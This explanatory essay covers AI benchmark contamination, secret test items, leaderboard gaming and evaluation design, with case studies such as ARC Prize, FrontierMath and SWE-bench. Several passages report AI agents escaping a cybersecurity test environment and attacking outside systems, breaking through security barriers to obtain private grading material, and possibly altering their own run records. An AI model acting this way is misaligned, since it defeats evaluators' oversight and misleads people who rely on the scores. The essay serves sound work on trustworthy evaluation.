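Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the approach to 61 fairly small models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model separately on each benchmark's practice items, then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks would agree on which of two models was better 88% of the time, up from 76%. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Much of the original disagreement seems to have come from differences in how well each model's earlier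 training had prepared it for each test.

Leaked items may therefore disturb rankings less than unequal practice does, at least among smaller models. Fresh items remove only the effect of leaks. Suppose models A and B would both score 60% on a subject from knowledge alone. Practice with multiple-choice questions adds 10 points to A's score, and memorised items add another 5 on the published test.

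| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Published multiple-choice items | 75% | 60% |
| Fresh multiple-choice items | 70% | 60% |
| Fresh items in an unfamiliar format | 60% | 60% |

On the fresh multiple-choice items, A loses the 5 points it gained from memory but is still 10 points ahead. It would also score 70% on those items if it knew 70% of the subject and had done no special practice. The evaluator could tell the two cases apart only by changing the format as well.

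In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared a base mathematics model with several versions that developers had trained further to reason, which scored an average of 27 points higher. The researchers then trained every model on one solved example and on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. The gap almost disappeared, but versions that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept an advantage, so their earlier training had probably taught them more than the format.

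However, giving every model the same practice doesn't fully separate familiarity from ability. Training an older model on 600,000 mathematics problems may make it better at mathematics, so it could catch up with a newer model that was better to begin with. The change of format on ARC and HellaSwag is more convincing evidence because it involved no extra training. The choice of practice dataset also matters, and changed one model's score by more than 16 points in one of Wang and Heckel's comparisons.

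Testing models after equal practice also measures what a model could do after more training, whereas most buyers use the model as it comes. A company that wants a model to repair software benefits from the developer's practice on software repair, if the practice carries over to real repairs. An evaluator could avoid familiar tasks by inventing very strange ones. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of invented languages to models, without sample answers, in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. Some models still produced exact translations, which memorised items can't explain. But a good score on an invented language is a poor predictor of how well a model repairs software.

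### What withholding the items prevents

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to which precautions fail to stop it. They define contamination broadly, as any route by which information about an answer reaches the model and raises its score independently of the ability the test is meant to measure. Withholding the items blocks only one of these routes.

| Type | What reaches the model | Does withholding the items stop it? | What else can help |
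|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, or a paraphrase or translation | Yes, while they stay private | Removing copies from the training data |
| Derivative | The published source of the item | No | Items that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | No | Questions whose answers nobody knew when training ended |
| Distributional | Many other items with the same pattern | No | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details |
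| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | No | Isolating the test and reading the record of each run |

A private medical test written from published case reports can have derivative contamination, because a model that has never seen the questions may have read the reports and remember each diagnosis. This is a problem if the test is meant to measure diagnostic skill, since a model could recall the diagnoses without being able to diagnose patients. A test of clinical rules, however, should reward remembering published rules.

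Distributional contamination is the form of contamination closest to training on the test task. To look for it, an evaluator can decide beforehand which changes should not affect difficulty, such as renaming the people in a word problem, and then compare scores on the original and altered versions. A clear drop on the altered version suggests that the model relied on the familiar pattern.

Agents can also find answers during a test. In a software benchmark, the history of a project's code may contain the fix that the agent has to write. Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that agents' scores fall when evaluators block access to later changes. Blocking the internet may not be enough either. In July 2026, models escaped a cybersecurity test environment and attacked outside systems, though accounts differ on whether the attack reached an answer key.

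Two outside coders used the scheme to classify what 29 documents disclosed about their tests. Their agreement was usually weak, with a median score of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about when a category applied, not about what the documents contained. The scheme is therefore more useful as a checklist for evaluators than as a way to measure how common each category is.

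### Unequal difficulty and small samples

Comparing published and fresh items works only if the two sets are equally hard, and even careful rewriting can change an item's difficulty. On HellaSwag, Xiao and Cheng found that clean base models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, because the paraphrases were harder for every model. Without a correction, this gap would have looked like widespread contamination.

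GSM1k's problems may have been slightly easier than GSM8K's. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.36 problems from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K. If the new problems were easier, the experiment understated how much GSM8K scores were inflated. But only 14 people took part, too few to rule out a modest difference in difficulty either way.

Faulty items can make a fresh test look harder too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score on one benchmark was 32%, but it scored over 87% on the items the experts checked and kept. The two scores cover different sets of items, so the difference between them doesn't measure the error. Still, a new test with more wrong answers in its key than the old one would lower scores even if no model had memorised anything.

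Epstein's AusClinBench, the test of Australian clinical rules, compares 28 models' scores on 30 public questions and 112 withheld ones, which is too small a comparison to establish much. The models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions, and only seven did better on them, whereas we would expect higher scores if the models had memorised them. Epstein takes this as a sign that the public questions are no easier than the withheld ones, and explicitly not as a test of contamination. Such a test would need either a canary string (a unique marker that could later show whether a model had trained on the items) or a published digital fingerprint of the withheld set.

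Epstein's interval for the gap, 1.5 to 6.3 points, accounts for the choice of models but not the choice of questions. If average accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, and Epstein had picked the public questions at random, the standard error of the gap would be about 6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The public set also has a smaller share of questions on immunisation and screening, the models' best subject (5 of 30, compared with 28 of the 112 withheld). Memorisation could therefore have added several points to the public scores without showing up in this comparison.

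With so few questions, a single mistake in the answer key noticeably affects scores. The key had an outdated answer to one public question, so 19 models were marked wrong for giving the current rule. When Epstein corrected the key in October 2026, the models' average score on the public questions rose by about 1.2 points.

Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, tested for memorization without needing two equally hard tests. Their system, FLAME, uses AI models to write multiple-choice questions from textbooks. It produced 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance for $515. Experts found errors in the answer key for 3 of 100 randomly picked machine-learning questions and for none of the 102 on finance.

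The researchers tested 12 models on the new questions, then checked whether three frontier models had memorised test questions. They hid one of the wrong options in a question and asked the model to guess it. A model can seldom guess the option's exact wording unless it has memorised the question. All three models guessed correctly much more often on existing benchmarks than on FLAME's questions.

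This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the older questions, but predictable patterns in the options could also explain part of the difference. The guessing test doesn't measure how many points memory added to a model's score. FLAME's questions also come from textbooks that the models may have been trained on, so derivative contamination is still possible. Two of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had helped to write or check the questions, which might give them an advantage.

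Evaluators can deal with unequal difficulty by measuring it before they publish any problems. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 22 models in 47 configurations on 820 new problems while all the problems were private, then released 615 and kept 205 private. Any score gap between the two parts in those first results can't come from training on the published problems, so it is a baseline for later models. If models scored 2 points lower on the public part than on the private part before release, and later models score 3 points higher on it, the 5-point change suggests inflation. The baseline is useful only while the 205 problems stay private.

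## AI evaluations that already withhold their items

Several AI evaluations already keep some or all of their items from the public. Most give every model the same fixed set of secret items. None of the evaluations in the table is known to draw a new random sample from a larger bank for each test, so we can learn more from them about secrecy than about random selection.

| Evaluation | What it tests | Published items | Withheld items |
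|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | 1,120 | 120 semi-private and 120 private |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | 25 | 55 semi-private and 55 private |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | A few samples | The rest, though OpenAI has most of them |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 2,500 | A private set for checking the public scores |
| AILuminate | Responses to hazardous requests | A sample of the practice prompts | About 12,000 official prompts |
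| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to real software | 731 | 858 in reserve and 276 based on companies' private code |
| M-GATE | Grammar and translation in 30 languages | A few examples | All the items in use |

A developer can have a copy of an unpublished test item, either because it paid for the item or because the item was entered into its model during testing.

### ARC's public, semi-private and private sets

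The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs a series of tests designed by the AI researcher François Chollet. In ARC-AGI-2, a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The foundation sends the puzzles it calls semi-private to models running on their developers' computers, under agreements that the developers will not keep the puzzles.

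Entrants in its annual competition submit their programs instead. Each program gets up to 12 hours on four graphics processors without internet access, so it can't send the puzzles to anyone (*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's winner scored 91.25% on the private set, compared with 24.03% for last year's winner.

One way to look for overfitting is to compare a system's public and semi-private scores. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports that a solver built on commercial models scored 76.1% on the public puzzles and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize accepts new ARC-AGI-2 results from outside teams if the two scores are within 3 points of each other. That limit is strict for sets of 120 puzzles, because if both sets were random draws, a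 solver with a true score of 70% would exceed it about 60% of the time by chance. Matching the sets for difficulty should reduce that figure, but a 3-point gap is still weak evidence of overfitting.

ARC Prize also tracks how the gap between public and semi-private scores changes. The public puzzles are already exposed, so a shrinking gap could mean that the semi-private ones are leaking. However, the gap also has to shrink as models approach 100% on both sets.

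Preparation for the format can raise both scores without affecting the gap. When ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. These are the colours ARC assigns to those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, take this as a strong sign that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. They can't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it helped.

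The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could deliberately prepare a model for the hidden puzzles. The model invents puzzles of the same kind, solves them and checks the answers automatically, and the developer trains it on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few puzzles in that format would be truly new to the model, even though nobody had seen the hidden ones.

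The foundation therefore made the hidden items in ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, deliberately unlike the public ones. The model plays simple games on a grid without being told the rules or the goal, and loses marks for using more moves than people do. Official rankings exclude public scores. The foundation also released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little those scores prove.

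The foundation also hired researchers to write a harness, the software that manages a model's memory and moves, after seeing only three of the games. A harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1% in one game the researchers had not seen, but the score stayed at 0 in another. The foundation concludes that gains from harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, but the first result suggests that they sometimes do.

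Verified scores on the semi-private games rose quickly:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

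The standard harness carries only a model's written notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an alternative that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. Switching to it raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points on the same secret games, so a score depends on the harness even when the items are withheld.

Every test uses all 55 semi-private games, so a company that broke its agreement could obtain the whole set after one test. A random draw from a larger bank would expose only part of the bank. Leaks probably don't explain most of the progress, because an offline program scored 72.56% in the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, which uses the fully private games. Entrants could still tune their programs to this type of game.

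Scores on the public and hidden games are hard to compare because ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of the games' difficulty. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier, while the current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, cite GPT-5.6 Sol scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This gap fits the first account, but familiarity with the public games could also produce it. Their own 99% is a self-reported score on the public games. They used a different model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which also pushes the total up.

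### When a developer owns the secret items

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group, introduced it in November 2024 and stressed that the problems were new and unpublished. Epoch disclosed in December that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, as OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with contributors, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

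A developer that holds the answers keeps some advantage even if it promises not to train on the items, because it can score many candidate models in private and publish the best result. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing power and a different selection of problems in its own test, so the difference between the two scores isn't evidence of cheating.

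Epoch has since kept part of the benchmark from its sponsor, OpenAI. OpenAI received the questions but not the solutions for about 50 of the original problems. In a later, harder set, OpenAI has 28 problems with solutions, and Epoch holds back another 20. In January 2026 Epoch reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. If access had helped a great deal, we would expect a higher success rate on the 28. But the two groups are small and may not be equally hard, so a modest advantage could easily go unnoticed.

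Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, has 2,500 public main questions and a private set meant to reveal whether models have overfitted to the public ones. The private set helps only if someone publishes scores on both sets. The questions aren't a random sample of expert knowledge, because the organisers rejected those that leading models of the time could answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, Claude Fable 5 set a record of 53% in June 2026 despite refusing 9% of the questions.

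### Private code, safety prompts and grammar

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can fix faults or add features in real software. Its public tasks come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code, which Scale AI hoped would deter AI developers from training on them. Scale AI holds back a second set of tasks to check for overfitting later. A third set is based on code bought from start-ups, and Scale AI publishes the scores on this set but not the tasks.

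When the benchmark came out in September 2025, GPT-5 completed about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of those based on private code. Claude Opus 4.1 completed about 23% and 18%. If the tasks were independent, the gap between public and private scores would be about three standard errors for GPT-5 and a little under two for Claude. The gaps could arise because the models remembered public code or because the start-ups' code is harder to work with.

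AILuminate, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, grades how safely chatbots respond to requests involving 12 types of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons publishes the hazard definitions and lets developers practice on about 12,000 prompts, then grades their systems on another 12,000 that the developers haven't seen. A chatbot that refused every request would do very well on both sets, so a buyer would also need a test of whether it answers harmless questions.

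M-GATE, from Burkert and colleagues, has a public leaderboard but publishes only example items that are not in use. It covers 53 models in 82 configurations, and testing a hosted model means sending the items to its provider. Some providers receive them under ordinary API terms (the standard conditions for software that connects to a model), without a special agreement. In the translation task, a model translates an English text into another language and back. A panel of AI judges from three providers then compares the result with the original, so those providers receive the secret texts too.

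Its grammar items are secret but not randomly sampled. Linguists wrote sentences around features that English lacks, then kept the sentences on which the leading models did worst. The best model scores 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score is useful for ranking models on difficult cases, but an editor can't use it to estimate how many errors a model would miss in ordinary text.

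### Trouble with two open rankings

SWE-bench Verified is the public predecessor of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by drawing 1,699 tasks at random from an older benchmark, having programmers check them, and keeping 500. Random selection did not prevent contamination, because the tasks and their solutions were already on the web.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks, in February 2026 for two reasons. First, every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some tasks, or the original programmers' fixes, from memory. Second, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, or about 82, had tests that could reject correct solutions. The best models were scoring around 80%, so they were failing only about 100 tasks, and flawed tests may have caused many of those failures.

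The two problems make each other worse. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, so a model that remembered the original fix could pass where a model that programmed better but had never seen the fix would fail. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

Chatbot Arena gets fresh questions from visitors to its website, who see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. However, in The Leaderboard Illusion, a 2025 paper, Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that some developers could test many private variants and publish only the best. They counted 27 from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4. When they submitted two identical copies of one model, the ratings differed by 17 points, so a developer with many variants could gain from luck alone.

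"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Chatbot Arena, which developers can use for training. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training roughly doubled its win rate on a related automated test.

LMArena, which ran the site, replied that any developer could test models before release and that its policy had been public for a year. It said testing variants helped developers find out what people liked. It also objected that the training experiment had used a different test, and argued that new votes after release would correct any lucky rating. That last argument is a good answer to the concern about luck, provided the new votes outnumber the old ones. It doesn't answer the complaint that developers with more private tests and more data learn more about what voters reward.

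Withholding items also doesn't help if the developer releases a different model from the one tested. Meta's Llama 4 entry reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard, but it was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked about thirtieth. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

ARC Prize tries to prevent this kind of selection. It tells developers they can't use its tests for repeated tuning, and it publishes results for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after the model's release, whether or not a sponsor likes them.

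### Keeping items secret while a model answers them

The simplest protection is a contract. ARC Prize requires providers to agree to zero data retention, meaning they delete prompts and answers instead of storing them. It also leaves web search off, because a model's search terms could reveal an item. It still expects some leakage over time, so it releases a new version of the test about once a year. If it discovers a violation, it can remove the results and ban the company.

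A contract of this kind can also change the test. Land notes that OpenAI's zero-retention mode disabled function calling, which lets a model use outside tools. This and service failures during the run may partly explain the solver's lower semi-private score.

In June 2026 Anthropic required everyone who used Claude Fable 5 to let it store prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to expose its hidden puzzles on those terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company needs the stored data to look for misuse that becomes visible only across many requests.

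Despite the dispute, Fable was soon on the leaderboard. The Decoder later cited ARC Prize scores of about 20% on ARC-AGI-3 for models of that class. Anthropic now offers some business customers a temporary zero-retention option, and is introducing a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. An arrangement like that could let an evaluator keep control of its test items without ending safety monitoring.

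Evaluators who test through a developer's service also need to know which model is answering. When Fable 5's safety filters flagged a question, the service either refused it or, in some set-ups, passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI measured a score of 93.2% on a set of graduate science questions when flagged questions could be passed to Opus, and 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure. Evaluators could tell when Opus had answered, but sometimes only by searching the logs.

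If evaluators run the model on their own machines, as in the ARC competition, they avoid both problems, because the developer never receives the items and can't substitute another model. But the developer has to hand over its model, and the owners of the most valuable models are reluctant to do that. The competition's four processors also limit entrants to fairly small models. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* uses a model with 27 billion parameters, which has time to generate about 62,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each grid it must produce.

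Secure hardware could let the developer keep its model secret and the evaluator keep its items secret. Each side encrypts its own material, and a protected part of the processor decrypts it only while the test is running. Before either side sends its key, the processor provides a signed record of the program it will run, so both sides can check that the program releases only the scores. OpenMined, a privacy software organisation, built a pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using a small public model and public questions as stand-ins. The method still depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer, and a test that lets agents browse the web or use outside tools would be much harder to secure.

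Items used only once need less protection, because a copy is little use once every model has taken the test. Until then, a developer whose model is tested last could benefit from an earlier leak.

Benchmarking Is Broken, a 2025 paper, proposes PeerBench, which combines several of these methods in something like a supervised exam. Contributors add secret items to a shared bank, models answer them in a sealed environment, and the organisers regularly retire old items and publish them. Other participants review the items, and contributors earn a reputation for writing good ones. Of these designs, PeerBench is the closest to a renewable item bank. The risk is that contributors could pass their items to a developer or favour a model they know well.

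Governments can test models before release and keep dangerous items secret for reasons besides fairness. In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested a Claude model in a classified environment to see whether it could reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons. The classified environment let testers ask questions that they couldn't safely send over an ordinary connection. The public couldn't examine the items and had to rely on brief descriptions of the results.

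Evaluators must guard private test material against the model as well as its developer. OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR reported in 2026 that agents under test had broken through security barriers and obtained private grading material. Angulo and colleagues add that a model's own record of a test can't prove that the model stayed inside the sealed environment, because it may have altered the record. The evaluator therefore needs separate monitoring that the agent can't reach.

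### What outsiders can't check

Mistakes in test items are harder to find when the items are secret. Researchers could discover the bad tests in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were public. In 2025, FutureHouse, a science research organisation, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. If the items had been withheld, only the evaluator and its chosen reviewers could have made either check.

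Outsiders also can't judge whether the items represent the domain, repeat the test themselves or see whether a funder influenced the questions. They had reason to worry about all three with FrontierMath, because for several weeks even some contributors didn't know who owned their work.

ARC Prize answers these concerns with rules about its conduct. It discloses its donors, which include AI companies, and says that donating does not give anyone access to hidden puzzles. Staff with a stake in a company can't take part in decisions about testing its models. A panel of three academics reviews the testing methods, data security and publication standards, but it does not check every result, so outsiders still have to trust ARC Prize to follow its rules.

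An auditor with access to the items could check more, and random sampling would keep the work manageable. If an auditor drew 100 items at random from a large bank, solved them independently and found no mistakes in the answer key, we could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the bank's answers are wrong. The auditor could use the same sample to estimate how well the bank covers the domain. However, people with the right expertise may be scarce, and each additional person with access could leak the items.

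Delayed publication lets outsiders check the items after the test. Before the test, the evaluator publishes a digital fingerprint of the items, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Once the items are out of use, the evaluator publishes them, and anyone can confirm that they match the fingerprint and look for errors. These checks come too late for a buyer who chose a model because of a faulty score. Publication also gives developers old items to practise on, as it gave teachers in Texas.

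Evaluators can disclose useful information without publishing any items. Angulo and colleagues propose a four-part form to accompany each score. The evaluator reports results for different groups of items; the time, computing power and help the model had; the evaluator's precautions against contamination; and whether the items have been replaced. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer, because outsiders often can't tell what a company used for training. Such a form seems needed, since only 13% of the documents in their audit reported the effort spent on getting the best performance from the model, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination.

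## Where training a model differs from teaching a class

Teachers and AI developers both gain by preparing for a test they can predict. But a developer can train a model on more text than any child could read, increase its budget when time runs short, and make 30 versions of a model before choosing which one to submit. Some of these differences make the case for randomly drawn, unpublished items stronger than it is in schools, and others make it weaker.

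### One examinee that never tires

In Wiliam's scheme, the pupils who sit the physics paper are chosen at random, so a teacher can't save effort by coaching only those pupils. A developer submits a single model, so only the test items can be drawn at random. Because the developer knows which model will be tested, AI evaluation lacks one of the protections that sampling provides in schools.

Developers sell a model with several settings, however, so it isn't quite a single examinee. Many of the 82 configurations that Burkert and colleagues tested differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. More reasoning improved translation but made some models worse at spotting grammatical errors. An evaluator could therefore draw the settings at random too, in roughly the proportions that customers use them. A developer that had prepared only its most expensive setting for the test would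 then gain less from doing so.

Other features of models make them easier to test. A child who retakes a test remembers it, but a model starts each run in the same state unless its developer has changed it. Burkert and colleagues ran their grammar test three times at each model's normal level of randomness. Within one language, a model's best and worst runs typically differed by 22 percentage points, about twice what chance would produce on 100 sentences. An examiner would never see such instability in a pupil, who sits an exam only once.

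Repeatable runs also allow experiments that would be awkward in a school. An evaluator can test whether one sentence in the instructions affects the answers by running the same model with and without that sentence. A school would need two equivalent groups of children, because a child who had seen one version would remember it when answering the other.

Retesting a model costs money, but marking a thousand extra answers costs far less than bringing a thousand extra pupils into an exam hall. An evaluator can afford a new draw for every important release, as long as someone keeps writing items. Still, Burkert and colleagues ran their translation task only once, because three more runs would have roughly quadrupled its cost. And an evaluator can retest an old model only while someone still offers it.

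### A published bank is safer with people

If a pupil has limited time to study, publishing more questions leaves less time for each. Angelis, Hale and Thibodeau (1980), in *Effects of Item Disclosure on TOEFL Performance*, tested this with an English exam for foreign students. They gave some students six past versions of the test and others 12. Judging by the students' questionnaires, both groups spent about the same time studying, but seeing the questions helped the group with six versions more. An examiner who has to publish old questions may therefore do better to publish a lot of them.

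People can still memorise a question bank if the reward is large enough. Until January 2012, learner drivers in Great Britain could buy books containing the actual multiple-choice questions for the theory test. The UK government's *Changes to the theory test* explains that officials stopped publishing the questions so that candidates couldn't learn the answers by rote. A year later they added questions that had never appeared in print. The car theory test pass rate in the next three months was 52.3%, down 7.2 percentage points from a year earlier, according to the Department for Transport's *Driving test, theory test and instructor statistics, January to March 2013*.

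The new questions may have been harder, and 17.5% fewer people took the test, so the candidates may have differed too. But the pass rate on the practical driving test hardly changed, which makes a general decline among learners less likely. The department thinks changing the questions lowered the theory pass rate, and the obvious reason is that candidates had memorised the old ones.

A model can memorise much more of a published question bank than a student can. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and one question from a published test, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 158 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval with their official solutions, including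 the original author's misspelling of "example".

The study adjusts each model's score by marking every recited item wrong. The table shows ERNIE's results on three benchmarks. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives its score on the items it did not recite.

| Benchmark | Items recited | Original score | Score with recited items marked wrong | Score on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
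| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

Across 20 benchmarks, the adjustment cut ERNIE's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. That drop overstates the inflation from memorisation, because a model that has memorised an item may also be able to solve it. ERNIE did almost as well on the OpenBookQA questions it did not recite as on the rest. On GSM8K it solved about 92% of the recited problems and 86% of the others, so memory may have added only about 5 points to its overall GSM8K score. The true figure could be larger, since ERNIE may also have trained on problems it didn't recite, and only a test with fresh items could show whether it is.

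Making a published bank very large, as with the English exam, might protect it only partly. ERNIE recited only 6.9% of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions and less than 0.1% of an even larger set, but 6.9% of MMLU is still nearly 1,000 questions. Size also isn't the only influence, since none of the four models recited any of the 500 problems in MATH-500. DeepSeek's base model recited 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA, so much depends on what each developer puts in its training data. The study counted only word-for-word matches that included the correct answer, so it would have missed questions that a model half remembered.

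A published bank of test items might therefore be safe with one model and useless with another, and an outsider couldn't tell which without testing for it. Drawing at random from a large published list can be enough to make pupils learn the whole list, but an evaluator testing models also has to withhold the items.

### What drilling displaces

Teaching to the test makes a school's results misleading and takes lesson time from material that isn't tested. Wiliam told Tes that the national curriculum for English covers reading, writing, speaking and listening, but that exams give reading more weight than writing and leave out speaking and listening. A teacher under pressure to raise results has no reason to spend time on those two skills, and the children may never make up the lessons they miss.

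A developer that wants a higher score in mathematics can buy more computing time and practice problems without training the model less on history. The main harm falls on customers who trust the score. Unpredictable items could still make that score more accurate, but English reformers also want them to free up time for the rest of the curriculum, and that argument is weaker for AI.

Developers do have limited resources. An engineer who spends a month writing practice tasks for one benchmark cannot spend that month on other work, and a benchmark that attracts the whole industry may shift research towards whatever it tests. This harm is more diffuse than the loss of a music lesson in a school, and a richer developer can avoid more of it.

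The larger budget also makes scores harder to interpret. A class that spends all its time on past exam papers learns little else, and a second test soon shows what it hasn't learned. A developer can pay for both general training and drilling, so its model may be very able as well as very well drilled. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for signs of drilling with MaxxBench, a test that changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 familiar software tasks.

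Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The two models lost similar amounts, so the altered tasks may have been harder. But both still completed most of the altered tasks, which they could hardly have done by repeating a memorised solution. An evaluator who saw only the original scores could not tell how much of them came from skill and how much from practice, which is a good reason to use unfamiliar items.

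### Copied questions and chosen candidates

Pupils leave an exam with only what they can remember of the questions, but if a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer may end up with a complete copy. This weakens the case for secret items, because the company with the most to gain from seeing them can get them even if they are never published.

Burkert and colleagues point out that the developer receives only the questions. Half of the sentences in their grammar test contain an error, and the developer would need professional linguists to identify them. A strong model would be unreliable for this, because the test's linguists kept the sentences that leading models tended to get wrong. An arithmetic test would be less well protected, because the developer could calculate the answers.

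Wang and Heckel's experiment showed that questions without answers are still useful for practice. Burkert and colleagues reuse the same items, so they accept that exposure builds up. Contracts and sealed computers reduce this risk, and using each item only once makes most copies useless.

The evaluator has to protect the scoring rules as well. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't say how high or low each voice may go. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions, gave the four vocal ranges used by the hidden tests. A musician might guess some of those ranges, since choral parts have conventional limits. But general knowledge doesn't explain an earlier result the paper cites, in which Schaeffer and Räuker changed a task to contradict a hidden rule and Kimi K3.1 kept applying the rule. In the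 new study, an AI judge found signs of hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while Kimi K3.1 Pro was working normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

Developers also have more control than schools over which test-takers are entered. A school can steer weak pupils towards easier exams, but a developer can train, say, 30 versions of a model and enter the one that scores best. Because luck helps decide which version that is, its score will be too high even if every item stays secret.

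In a sampled school test, the examiner can choose pupils from the register so that the head teacher doesn't decide who takes part. An AI evaluator can similarly test the version on public sale instead of one the developer supplies. It can also retest the top-scoring model on new items. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a suitable structure for this, with 500 test questions, 498 published practice questions, and 672 questions held in reserve in case the test leaks. An evaluator could use such a reserve to check a surprising top score, although doing so would expose some of the reserve questions.

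### An average that names no developer

Moss would reduce teaching to the test by giving no school an official result from the national sample. This removes the incentive more thoroughly than any secret bank of test items could. But a hospital choosing an AI model needs to know how that model performs, and Angulo and colleagues note that claims based on benchmark scores already inform decisions about patients, defendants and applicants. Most AI evaluations have to report results for named models, so they can't have the low stakes that Moss's scheme depends on.

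The nearest counterpart would be an estimate for the whole industry that names no developer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, has some of these features. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it combines results from tests of over 30 models since November 2023 to show general trends. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the aim is to inform decision makers and the public, not to recommend policy. One finding is that the time testers needed to discover a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

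A minister could use figures like these to decide how urgently to strengthen computer security, or to judge whether a law rests on an outdated idea of what AI can do. Moss wanted the national school sample to support one-off studies too, for example on the effects of Covid-19. An AI survey could similarly cover fraud one year and laboratory work the next.

A single developer would gain little by gaming the average. If one of 30 models scored 15 points too high, the average would rise by only half a point, and nobody would credit that developer with the improvement.

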